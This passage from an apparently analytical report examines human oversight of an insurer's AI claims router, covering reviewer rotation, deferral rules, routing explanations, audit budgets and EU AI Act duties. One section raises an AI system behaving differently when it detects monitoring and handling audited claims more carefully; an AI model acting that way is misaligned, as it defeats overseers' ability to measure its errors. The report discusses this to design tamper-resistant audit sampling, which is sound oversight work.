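Many difficult claims stay open for days while the adjuster waits for a surveyor or a police report. When she changes stream, someone else may have to take them over. If each adjuster has 20 open claims, and each handover takes five minutes of two people's time, rotating the whole team once a month takes 3,000 minutes, or 2.5 per cent of staff time, which is more than the 1.5 per cent lost to slower work.

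The new adjuster may also miss something that her predecessor knew but never wrote down, such as a doubt about a witness. Hospitals provide the best-known evidence that organisations can reduce handover errors. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, and the spoken handovers took hardly any longer. The study compared periods before and after the change without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

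An insurer can avoid most handovers, because a claim doesn't need constant attention the way a patient does. When an adjuster changes stream, she can finish her old claims herself and take new ones only from the new stream. For the few she has to pass on, a short note should cover what she has checked, what she is waiting for and what worries her.

### Replacing the reviewer

Financial auditing has the longest experience of replacing reviewers to keep them independent. An auditor who has checked the same company for 15 years may trust its managers too readily, and may not want to lose the fee. US law therefore requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, though the audit firm can stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

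A new auditor has to learn how the client works and may miss things in the meantime. In a 2003 GAO survey of the largest US audit firms, nearly all expected a first-year audit after a compulsory change of auditor to cost over 20 per cent more than later audits. These firms stood to lose clients if rotation became compulsory, so they had a reason to estimate high.

Long before the EU rule, Italy made companies change audit firms after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of audited accounts there was lower in a new firm's first three years than in later years. They judged quality by unusual accounting adjustments, which are only an indirect sign of a poor audit.

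Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that Italian auditors became more conservative in the last three years before a compulsory change of audit firm. Perhaps they took more care because a competitor would soon be reviewing their work. If so, compulsory rotation can improve reviews before anyone new arrives, and comparing new auditors with established ones will miss part of its benefit.

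The case for replacing claims reviewers is weaker because they don't depend on the machine for a fee. If a reviewer's bonus depends on how many of the machine's decisions she approves, the insurer should change the bonus. Mitchell and colleagues call for this kind of separation, so that nobody oversees output they benefit from approving.

Habit is a better reason to rotate reviewers. A reviewer who has accepted a garage's high prices for two years may have stopped noticing them, and may not want to admit that she should have objected earlier. Her replacement has no such history, but also doesn't know which garages caused trouble last year.

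The insurer can get a second opinion without losing that knowledge. Each month, a colleague from another stream could decide 20 of one reviewer's closed claims again, without seeing the original decisions. At 12 minutes each, this takes 240 minutes, or 0.2 per cent of the team's time. If the two disagree often, and mostly in the same direction, one of them has probably drifted from the standard. Reviewers who know that a colleague will recheck some of their claims may also take more care, as the Italian auditors seem to have done.

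### Teams too small to rotate

An office with two reviewers can have them swap streams, but then neither has recent experience of their new stream. An office with only one reviewer can't rotate at all. Her habits become the office's standard, and she may have no colleague who could tell her that that standard has shifted.

Two small offices could exchange closed claims instead. If a two-person office rereads 20 routine claims from its partner each month, at 4 minutes each, the work takes 80 minutes, or 0.5 per cent of its staff time. Each office sees how the other handles ordinary work and gets an independent check on its own decisions. The offices should choose the claims at random, since a reviewer who picks which of her own claims to send will probably leave out those she is least sure about.

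## Explaining why a case went to a person or the machine

A reviewer who moves to storm claims sees only some of them, and she may well ask what puts a claim in her queue. A *routing explanation* is a statement of why a case went to a person or to the machine. It differs from an explanation of the machine's answer, and either kind of explanation can cover one claim or all of them.

| | One claim | All claims |
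|---|---|---|
| The answer | "Refused because the cover lapsed in March" | "The machine refuses claims when cover has lapsed" |
| The routing | "Sent to you because two invoices disagree" | "Claims with conflicting invoices go to people" |

A message attached to a referred claim gives the team no information about the claims that are never referred to them. The 15 people could read all 500 messages a day without learning that the machine settles claims that have no invoice. They could learn that from a description of the routing rules. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, and systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift across many.

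### When a person should get the case

Computer scientists call the problem of choosing who decides each case *learning to defer*. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it in 2018.

Let *m* be the chance that the machine gets a claim wrong and *h* the chance that an adjuster does. If an error costs *C* and a review costs *r*, the machine's expected cost is *mC* and the adjuster's is *hC* + *r*. The adjuster should get the claim when the machine's expected cost is higher, which means when:

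*m* > *h* + *r* ÷ *C*

Suppose an error costs 100, an adjuster's review costs 2, and she errs on 5 per cent of claims. Her expected cost per claim is 5 + 2 = 7. If the machine has an 8 per cent chance of error on a claim, its expected cost is 8, so the claim should go to her. If the chance is 6 per cent, the machine should keep the claim, because its expected cost is only 6.

The explanation for the first claim could read, "The machine gets about 8 in 100 claims like this wrong and you get about 5, a large enough difference to justify your time." For the second, it could read, "The machine gets about 6 in 100 claims like this wrong and you get about 5, too small a difference to justify your time." The second explanation may surprise a team that assumes the machine keeps only the claims it decides better than people. The 9,500 claims it keeps include some, like this one, that an adjuster would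 decide more accurately.

The cost of an error also matters. If an error on a large claim costs 1,000, the risk at which the claim should go to the adjuster falls from 7 per cent to 5.2, so the adjuster should get the claim with a 6 per cent risk. A single confidence threshold misses this because it treats every error as equally expensive. Changing the price put on staff time can move even more cases. In simulations for *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the system gave people every case when the penalty for deferring was close to zero, and left more to the machine as the penalty rose.

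### How good is the adjuster?

The same two claims can go to different places if the insurer changes its estimate of the adjuster's skill.

| Adjuster's estimated error rate | Her expected cost | Claim the machine would miss 8% of the time | Claim the machine would miss 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | Adjuster | Adjuster |
| 5% | 7 | Adjuster | Machine |
| 7% | 9 | Machine | Machine |

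The insurer will rarely know her error rate this precisely. If a colleague checks 100 of her decisions and finds 5 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, so the right bar could be between 3.6 and 13.3 per cent. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 1,800 checked decisions. A team-wide estimate is easier to get, and using it avoids telling someone her personal error rate 33 times a day.

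Mistakes near the bar cost little. If her true error rate is 3 per cent and the machine keeps a claim with a 6 per cent risk, the insurer loses 1, half the cost of a review. But the explanation would still be wrong about who was the better choice, so it should describe the error rates as estimates, and the insurer should update them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the problem of experts whose skill changes.

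The rule also leaves out what an adjuster learns from a claim. If she gets worse at reviewing claims, it sends her fewer, and with less practice she may get worse still. Reserved cases can correct for this. The insurer can subtract the value of practice from the cost of the review. If that value is 1.5 for an ordinary claim, she gets the claim with a 6 per cent risk after all, and the honest explanation is that she got it for practice.

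### When the queue is full

Staff numbers usually limit how many claims people can take. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) cap the share of cases referred to people and, within that cap, choose the range of scores to refer that makes people and machine together as accurate as possible.

After a storm, the insurer might receive twice as many claims and still have room for only 500 in the queue. If the bar rises from 7 to 12 per cent, the machine keeps the claim with an 8 per cent risk because the queue is full. The team won't see that reason on any claim it receives, because it applies only to claims the machine kept. The insurer should therefore add each day's bar to the dashboard's record of threshold changes, along with the number of claims that should have gone to an adjuster but didn't.

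### Telling people that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested how people respond when they learn that an AI has passed a case to them. Conservationists in the Serengeti use motion-triggered cameras, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The researchers built a router that sends 1 per cent of pictures to people, and estimated that it would cut human work from about 302 hours a month to 3.

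They then asked 198 people to judge whether each of 80 referred pictures contained an animal. Each person saw 20 pictures with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The lower two figures here are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Share of pictures judged correctly | No notice | Notice that the AI deferred |
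|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

The notice helped people, but showing them the AI's prediction did harm. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent in the other conditions. Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate, but this is a guess because they didn't measure how long people looked.

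Part of the 3.5-point gain could also have come from people taking less care over pictures without the notice. The participants didn't know that the AI had deferred on all 80 pictures, so those without the notice may have looked easy. The claims team already knows that its queue contains hard claims, so a bare notice would add little unless the insurer mixed in reserved claims.

The harm from showing predictions may not carry over to the insurer either. The researchers chose pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half, which made its predictions worthless as a guide, but the machine's drafts on hard claims are right four times in five. The insurer might do best to show these drafts selectively. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which a program showed people a risk score only when it calculated that the score would be more accurate than their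 first estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

Bondi and colleagues' figures also show why a router needs error rates for the kind of case it refers. The volunteers who labelled the whole collection were individually right 96.1 per cent of the time, while participants in the experiment were right on only 58.4 per cent of referred pictures when shown no message. The two groups were different people and the referred pictures were unusually hard, but a router that relied on the first figure would still greatly overestimate how much people add on hard pictures.

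### A notice that may have led to missed treatments

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a similar notice on 259 hospital clinicians, with less encouraging results (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. The condition has three common causes, which can occur together and need different treatments.

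The clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI scored how likely each cause was. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's scores. For the other group, the researchers hid the scores that were mostly wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Clinicians in that group first had to confirm that the notice was not evidence of whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the diagnoses on which the AI was mostly wrong.

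| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores hidden, with a notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores returned unneeded treatments to their level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the notice to mean that the condition was absent, or that the causes the AI did score came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

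Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise from 31 to 42 per cent. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real router can't do that, so its benefits would probably be smaller.

An insurer could run into the same trouble if the machine valued the damaged roof and carpet in a claim but left the ceiling blank, with a notice that it was deferring to the adjuster. The adjuster might then close the claim with nothing allowed for the ceiling. It would be safer to refer the whole claim to her, or to make her enter a figure for every item before she can close it.

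Neither experiment tested the effect of giving a reason, and people may benefit from good routing without even being told about it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, cites work by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI passed tasks to people. Performance and satisfaction improved whether or not people knew the AI was passing them tasks.

### Arguing with the allocator

An adjuster who thinks the routing is wrong needs to know why her alternative would be worse. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, built a program meant to explain this. It divides tasks among people, which is a different problem from the insurer's, but its method of explanation could also apply to the insurer's.

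The program simulates a negotiation in which the people take turns proposing a division of the tasks. Each person accepts a proposal if she doesn't expect to do better by holding out. The program works backwards from the last possible proposal to find a division that everyone would accept.

Someone may still object and propose an alternative, usually because she underestimates how hard the work is for her colleagues. The program then starts a new negotiation from her proposal, using how hard the work actually is for each person. It shows her which colleagues would refuse the proposal and how the negotiation would end. The outcome is never better for her than the original division.

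In one study, 38 students considered two scenarios, dividing a restaurant meal and dividing a class project. In another, 40 considered how to divide the work on a research paper. Most accepted the program's division as fair. In the first study, the students who objected rated three explanations from 1 to 5: the simulated negotiation, a full list of everyone's costs, and a bare statement that the others would refuse.

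| | Meal: easy to understand | Meal: convincing | Project: easy to understand | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Full list of costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Simulated negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The bare statement was easy to follow but persuaded few people. The negotiation was the most convincing explanation for the class project, which had more tasks, but also the hardest to understand. Fewer than half of the 38 students rated the explanations, and none of them had to do the work being divided. Zahedi and colleagues also didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a bad division, which matters because a convincing explanation of one would do harm.

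The insurer can borrow the idea of explaining a decision by comparing it with the alternative a person has in mind. When an adjuster asks why the machine kept a roof claim, the program can show her the comparison of 6 with 7. She can then dispute a particular number, for example by pointing out that she errs on far fewer than 5 per cent of roof claims. If an audit supports her, the insurer should change the estimate so that future claims go to the right place.

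### What transparency does for awareness

Automation researchers call a display *transparent* when it lets people see what a system is doing and why. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, mostly on military tasks. Nine measured situation awareness. Some of these found that transparency improved it, others found no effect, and none found a decline.

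Only two of the experiments that reported workload found that the extra information increased it. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. In the rest, workload stayed the same or fell, perhaps because people no longer had to work out for themselves what the system was doing.

The benefits of seeing a system's reasons depended on the person's job. People who approved or rejected the system's proposals made better decisions when they could see them, and people who supervised a system and could take over also tended to do better. The results were unclear for people who only watched, and the claims team can't even watch the 9,500 claims.

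Where the information appeared also mattered. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three experiments in a nuclear plant simulator. Operators responded faster and found the work less demanding when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled. When separate screens showed what a plant-wide system was doing, operators' awareness didn't improve and they detected fewer problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. The insurer should therefore put a routing reason on the claim, next to the invoices it refers to.

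These experiments used small samples and mostly students or other non-experts. A later meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, is more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises it as finding that transparency made people working with automation much more accurate and somewhat faster, and improved their situation awareness. Transparency also made them rely on the automation more, which helps only when the automation is right.

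*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a study in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used a program that advised them on keeping aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the program recommended a manoeuvre that would put one aircraft in the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes. They coped much better with this first failure and gave better answers to questions about the traffic.

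That display showed the controllers the airspace, so they could see for themselves that the advice was bad. It contained no reasons. For the claims team, the closest equivalent is seeing the claims that the machine handled, so the experiment is better evidence for audits than for messages about routing.

### Explaining the rules in advance

Pharmer and colleagues' experiments bear on whether to explain each case or the rules. Students steered a simulated ship with advice from an imperfect program. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the program took the rules of navigation into account. They followed its advice to turn 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier study, and were less likely to follow wrong advice (68 against 85 per cent).

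The explanation may account for only part of this apparent improvement in judgement. The comparison is between separate studies, and the researchers had also changed the program so that it actually took those rules into account.

The second experiment, with 56 students, showed half of them how confident the program was in each recommendation. These students did no better than the others, and followed wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those not shown the confidence figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result for a different task, in which showing people more about the system's reasoning helped but showing its confidence did not make them more accurate.

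An insurer that printed the machine's confidence score on every referred claim would thus be using the form of explanation with the weakest support. A page describing the routing rules looks more promising. It could list the factors the router uses, give the current threshold, and show a few pairs of similar claims where one went to the team and the other stayed with the machine. The insurer should keep the exact limits from customers, since a dishonest customer could split a large claim into several small ones to avoid human review.

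### Trust without understanding

An explanation may make people trust the routing more without making them better at judging it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who felt more comfortable delegating to AI were considerably more confident in the result, but their results were no better. The study didn't test explanations, but it is another sign that confidence in a result is a poor guide to its quality.

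So the insurer should test whether the explanations work rather than ask staff whether they find them helpful. It could give each adjuster 20 old claims, half of which the machine had kept, and ask where each one went. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If scores don't improve after the team reads the page of rules, the page needs rewriting. The exercise also shows each adjuster the ten claims the machine kept, which they would otherwise never have seen.

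Staff who score well can predict the routing but may still not recognise when it is wrong. The insurer could test this by including a few claims that audits showed the machine should have referred to a person, and asking staff which claims look misrouted.

### Expecting difficulty

An explanation can also bias the reader. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the average difficulty rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.17 without AI and 1.27 with the notice. The difference is small, and the researchers didn't test whether it was due to chance. Still, an adjuster who reads that a claim is difficult may look for a complication and delay an honest customer.

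The wording can reduce this risk. "Two invoices disagree" gives her something to check, whereas "high-risk claim" only makes her suspicious. The system can show any error rates after she has decided.

An auditor should not see any of the explanation until she has answered, because a true explanation would reveal which claims were planted. She can then see why the machine kept the claim. An audit is the only time an explanation of a single case shows someone how the machine treats the claims it handles.

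### When the stated reason is not the real one

A language model can write a plausible reason for any routing decision, even if that reason played no part in it. Zahedi and colleagues avoid this by building the explanation from the same calculation that produced the allocation. The insurer can do the same if its router compares expected costs. It would record the error estimates, costs and threshold when each case is routed, then insert them into a fixed sentence.

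Explaining why the machine's error estimate was high is harder. If the message gives two conflicting invoices as the reason, a program can make the invoices agree and run the router again. If the claim still goes to a person, the conflict may not have been the reason. But a claim can also have two sufficient reasons, such as conflicting invoices and a missing police report, so that removing only one would not change where the claim goes. In that case the program should remove both. It could check every referred claim overnight, and an analyst would need to look only at the kinds of reason that often fail this test.

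Even a faithful explanation repeats any mistake in the score. If the machine misreads an invoice but puts the risk of error at 1 per cent, "kept because the risk of error was 1 per cent" accurately explains the routing but doesn't help the customer. Routing explanations therefore can't replace audits.

### Ten seconds a claim

The main running cost is reading time, which depends on how many claims carry a message and how long it is.

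| Form of explanation | Minutes a day | Staff-time share |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second reason on all 500 referred claims | 83 | 1.4% |
| 30-second reason on all 500 | 250 | 4.2% |
| 30-second reason that people open on one claim in ten | 25 | 0.4% |
| 10-second reason on 95 audited claims, after the answer | 16 | 0.3% |
| Page of routing rules, 10 minutes per person each month | 7.5 | 0.1% |

If an analyst spends ten days setting this up and the insurer uses it for two years, the setup adds about 0.1 per cent. Adjusters may recover some of the reading time. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision with a highly transparent display and 18 seconds with a less transparent one. A message that points an adjuster to the conflicting invoices could easily save her the ten seconds it takes to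 read.

A message that saves no time has to prevent errors to be worth reading. Suppose the review cost of 2 in the routing rule stands for the 12 minutes a hard claim takes. Ten seconds of reading then counts as about 0.03 and an error as 100, so the message justifies its reading time if it prevents one error in 3,600 claims, or about one every seven working days. A message that causes one extra error a week does as much harm as the time spent reading it. Effects that small would be hard to detect in an experiment, so the insurer should begin with the page of rules and short factual reasons. It can drop the reasons if adjusters who see them do worse on checked claims than those who don't.

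## Combining the measures within a fixed budget, and the case for spending less

An insurer that adopted every measure at the sizes described so far would spend about a quarter of its staff time on them. Suppose it sets aside 15 per cent instead, which is 900 minutes a day. The team could otherwise decide 75 hard claims in that time, so the insurer must either accept a growing backlog or hire just over two more people.

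### Two ways to spend 900 minutes

Both plans below include the dashboard, five planted claims a day and the page of routing rules. The audit plan spends the rest of the budget on random audits. The mixed plan has fewer audits, adds reserved claims and moves all 15 people to a new stream each month. In both plans, adjusters work out an audited claim before they see the machine's answer, and a second adjuster settles any disagreement.

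| Minutes a day | Audit plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 572 (143 claims) | 248 (62 claims) |
| Reserved claims | 0 | 240 (60 claims) |
| Settling disagreements | 23 | 19 |
| Monthly rotation | 0 | 90 |
| Dashboard and drift report | 199 | 199 |
| Planted claims | 95 | 95 |
| Page of routing rules | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 897 | 899 |

The next table assumes that staff find errors in 1 per cent of the claims they check, and that the new fault is the one described earlier, which causes 19 misread invoices a day.

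| What the insurer gets | Audit plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate after 20 working days (95% interval) | 0.7–1.4% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Chance that staff meet a new fault within five days | 76% | 71% |
| Ordinary claims each person works out in a month | 191 | 163 (80 of them reserved) |

The plans are more alike than they sound. A reserved claim and a blind audit take the same time and yield the same kind of label, so the mixed plan's slightly worse figures come entirely from rotation. Rotation takes 90 minutes, which would be enough to label 21 more claims a day. Rotating five people a month instead of 15 would free enough time for 14 of those.

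The mixed plan's figures include the reserved claims as well as the audits. The insurer can combine them only if a program draws both at random and keeps the machine's hidden answer to each. If managers picked the reserved claims for their training value, only the 62 audits would count. The interval would then widen to 0.5–1.7 per cent, and the chance of encountering the fault within five days would fall to 46 per cent.

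Staff may also see a misread invoice without recognising the error. If they recognise half of the errors they see, their chance of spotting the fault within five days is 51 per cent under the audit plan and 46 per cent under the mixed plan.

The audit plan looks like the better choice, provided the audits are blind. If auditors see the machine's answer first, they still look at 191 ordinary claims a month but decide none of them unaided, and only the mixed plan gives people practice. The mixed plan would also be better if adjusters learn much more from a claim when a customer is waiting, but nobody has shown that they do.

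### What the measures need from one another

The dashboard's error rates depend on people's answers. Reserved claims can supply some of these answers, but the insurer leaves urgent claims out of the reserved scheme, so only audits cover them. If 5 per cent of the machine's claims are urgent, the insurer would check about 62 of them a month under the mixed plan and 143 under the audit plan. It could audit urgent claims at a higher rate and weight the results accordingly.

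The planted claims show how far to trust these labels. If staff catch half of the planted errors, the audit plan's observed 1 per cent becomes an estimated 2 per cent, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.0 per cent after allowing for uncertainty in that catch rate. But the insurer can safely plant errors only in the audit queue, because an adjuster with a live claim might try to ring a customer who doesn't exist. So under the mixed plan, the insurer has to assume that people are about as accurate on reserved claims as on audited ones.

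Rotation can distort the labels, because newcomers' mistakes will raise the number of disagreements at the start of each month even if the machine hasn't changed. The dashboard should mark the rotation dates next to the threshold changes.

### Who draws the sample

The router's own scores must not determine which of its decisions people audit. Suppose an engineer tries to save time by exempting the 8,000 of the 9,500 claims that the router scores above 0.99. The team can now audit almost one in ten of the remaining 1,500, but if the misread invoices all score above 0.99, no auditor will see one.

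This can happen without anyone meaning to hide anything, but deception is a more worrying possibility. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, includes deceptive behaviour among the obstacles to monitoring and cites researchers who warn that an AI system could act differently when it detects that someone is watching. A router that could predict which claims people would audit might handle those claims more carefully than the rest.

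A separate program should therefore draw the sample from the complete log after the machine has decided, using random numbers that the router can't read. Someone should also compare the log with the insurer's payment records and letters of refusal to find any missing claims, which otherwise couldn't be selected.

The router's score can still help decide which claims to sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The insurer can do that safely if the score can only raise a claim's chance of selection above a fixed minimum, such as 1 in 200.

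### The case for automated checks

Someone could accept these calculations and still think 900 minutes is far too much. They could argue that automated checks catch more errors than people do, and that human involvement can even make decisions worse. On this view, the insurer should let software check software and put its staff back on hard claims, where their time is better used.

There is good evidence that people are weak checkers. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, an automated check stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6 per cent. An insurer can't assume that an automated check on claims would do as well. But if it caught only half of the machine's 190 daily errors and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the correct decisions, it would flag 95 wrong decisions and 93 right ones a day.

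Reviewing those 188 flags at 4 minutes each takes 752 minutes, which fits within the 900. Even if staff recognise only half of the flagged errors, they correct about 48 wrong decisions a day, compared with one or two from the audit plan's 143 random audits. On this measure, the opponents are right about the better use of people's time.

Some evidence from medicine supports the claim that people make decisions worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that such tasks don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, review evidence that people sometimes accept a system's mistakes and sometimes override accurate answers. They also cite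 cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and call the results mixed.

Many reviewers work in conditions that almost guarantee failure. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A doctor who lacks time may add nothing to the AI's answer, but we can't infer from this what the same doctor would add with enough time.

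The objection applies mainly to people who decide live cases. It is a good reason to check an adjuster's answer to a reserved claim before sending it out, and fairness to the customer is another. It is a much weaker argument against audits, because an auditor's mistake reaches a customer only if the second adjuster makes it too.

### Price's spot checks

Nicholson Price, a law professor at Michigan, has developed a version of this argument for medicine. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price says clinicians often fail to catch AI errors, partly because they lack time and partly because they come to defer to a machine that is usually right. Clinicians are also often unavailable. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer is of no use to a clinic that doesn't have one.

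Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, concludes that placing final responsibility on the physician poorly reflects modern medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have developers test whether their systems work with minimal oversight by clinicians. Once a system is on the market, experts could spot-check it or audit random samples. While clinicians remain involved, hospitals should give them clear and limited roles.

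This proposal would still preserve some human overview. Price would remove the clinician who approves each answer but keep the random audit, which gives a better estimate of how often the system errs. But the staff who work beside the system might lose their overview if the auditors work somewhere else.

Distant auditors may also miss local failures. The Regulatory Review describes one of Price's examples, a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Performance also changes over time. Price (2026) recalls in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that systems for predicting sepsis became much less accurate in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed which patients were in hospital.

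Suppose experts audit 1,900 cases a month, spread evenly over 100 hospitals. If the AI errs on 1 per cent of cases at 99 hospitals and 10 per cent at the other, the national error rate is 1.09 per cent. The hospital with the higher error rate contributes 19 cases to the sample. On average about two of them will contain errors, but there is a 14 per cent chance that none will. A national audit of this size can show that the product works on average, but each hospital would need its own sample to learn whether it works there.

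### What automated checks leave out

The insurer's automated check has the same gap. It flags 95 wrong decisions a day, but nobody knows how many it misses. If the check deteriorates and catches only a quarter of the machine's errors, it will flag 48 of them a day instead of 95, and the machine will appear to have improved.

To estimate how many errors the check misses, people have to audit a random sample of the claims it passed. Reviewing flagged claims can't provide this estimate, however many the staff review. If the check misses 95 errors a day and auditors recognise every error in their sample, a month of 143 audits a day would let the insurer estimate that the check catches between 41 and 61 per cent of errors.

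Anyone who builds an automated check also needs cases with known answers to test it on. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test set with more defects, which planted claims can supply, gives a steadier figure, but the tester then has to reweight the results to match the real stream.

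A check also requires a standard. It can show that the machine correctly refused a claim because the customer missed the 30-day deadline for reporting damage, but not whether the insurer should enforce that deadline against people who spent the month in hospital. Someone with authority has to decide that, and they are more likely to notice the question after seeing a few such refusals.

Finally, if the machine has to be switched off, someone must take over the most urgent claims, which recent practice should make easier.

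Each of these replies has a weakness. A second AI system from another company could supply labels without getting tired, and its mistakes might be less like the first system's than an adjuster's mistakes are. The insurer would need perhaps only a few hundred trusted answers to check this. A handful of thoughtful people with a good list of examples can judge the insurer's goals without all 15 auditing claims every day.

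The reply about taking over is the weakest, because the team couldn't cover the full volume and there is little evidence that small amounts of practice preserve skill.

People also won't keep up as the work grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines several failures, including oversight "that saturates faster than humans can intervene". This is a serious problem for anyone who must approve each action, but less so for a random audit, which doesn't have to grow with the machine's workload.

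### How small could the budget be?

These replies justify some human overview, but not necessarily 15 per cent. With 5 per cent, or 300 minutes a day, the insurer could keep a simpler dashboard. A weekly meeting would replace the daily reading, and staff would investigate one alert a week. The insurer could reuse each planted claim for all 15 people, keep the page of rules and still audit 32 claims a day.

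| | 5% budget | Audit plan (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits a day | 32 | 143 |
| Observed error rate after 20 working days | 0.4–2.1% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Chance of meeting a new fault within five days | 27% | 76% |
| Ordinary claims per person in a month | 43 | 191 |

Whether the other 600 minutes are worth spending depends on what an error costs. In the routing example, an error cost 100 and a 12-minute review cost 2, so 600 minutes cost the same as one error. The 111 extra audits would correct about one more wrong decision a day, so they would roughly cover their cost if correcting a decision a day late still undoes the harm.

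They would also reveal new faults sooner. If staff recognise half of the misread invoices they meet, they spot the fault after an average of about 7 or 8 working days with the larger budget and about 32 with the smaller one. Finding it earlier spares around 460 customers. At these prices the larger budget easily pays for itself. If an error cost only 10, the insurer would need about five such faults a year to justify the larger budget.

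The case for the smaller budget is much stronger when nobody has time to read the flags an automated check produces. An insurer with a fixed number of staff should then cut its random audits towards 32 a day and use the time to review flags. The range for its estimate of the share of errors the check catches would widen from 41 to 61 per cent to about 32 to 73 per cent. But if errors cost as much as in the routing example, reviewing flags saves enough money that the insurer should hire people to do it and leave the audits uncut.

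### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law will require human oversight of some AI systems, but most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

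According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main new duties since 2 August 2026 concern transparency, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI and marking AI-generated content. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

When the high-risk duties take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 will require deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk, they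 must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

Neither article requires random audits, reserved cases, dashboards, rotation or routing explanations. A deployer could use any of them to meet the general duties, and a provider's instructions could make one compulsory in practice. The American rule is far more specific, requiring laboratories to reread 10 per cent of negative smears.

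Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The claims team could have a stop button and full authority to press it, but not know enough to tell when they should. The Act's duty to let overseers notice anomalies suggests that they need some kind of overview, but doesn't establish how much of the stream they must see.

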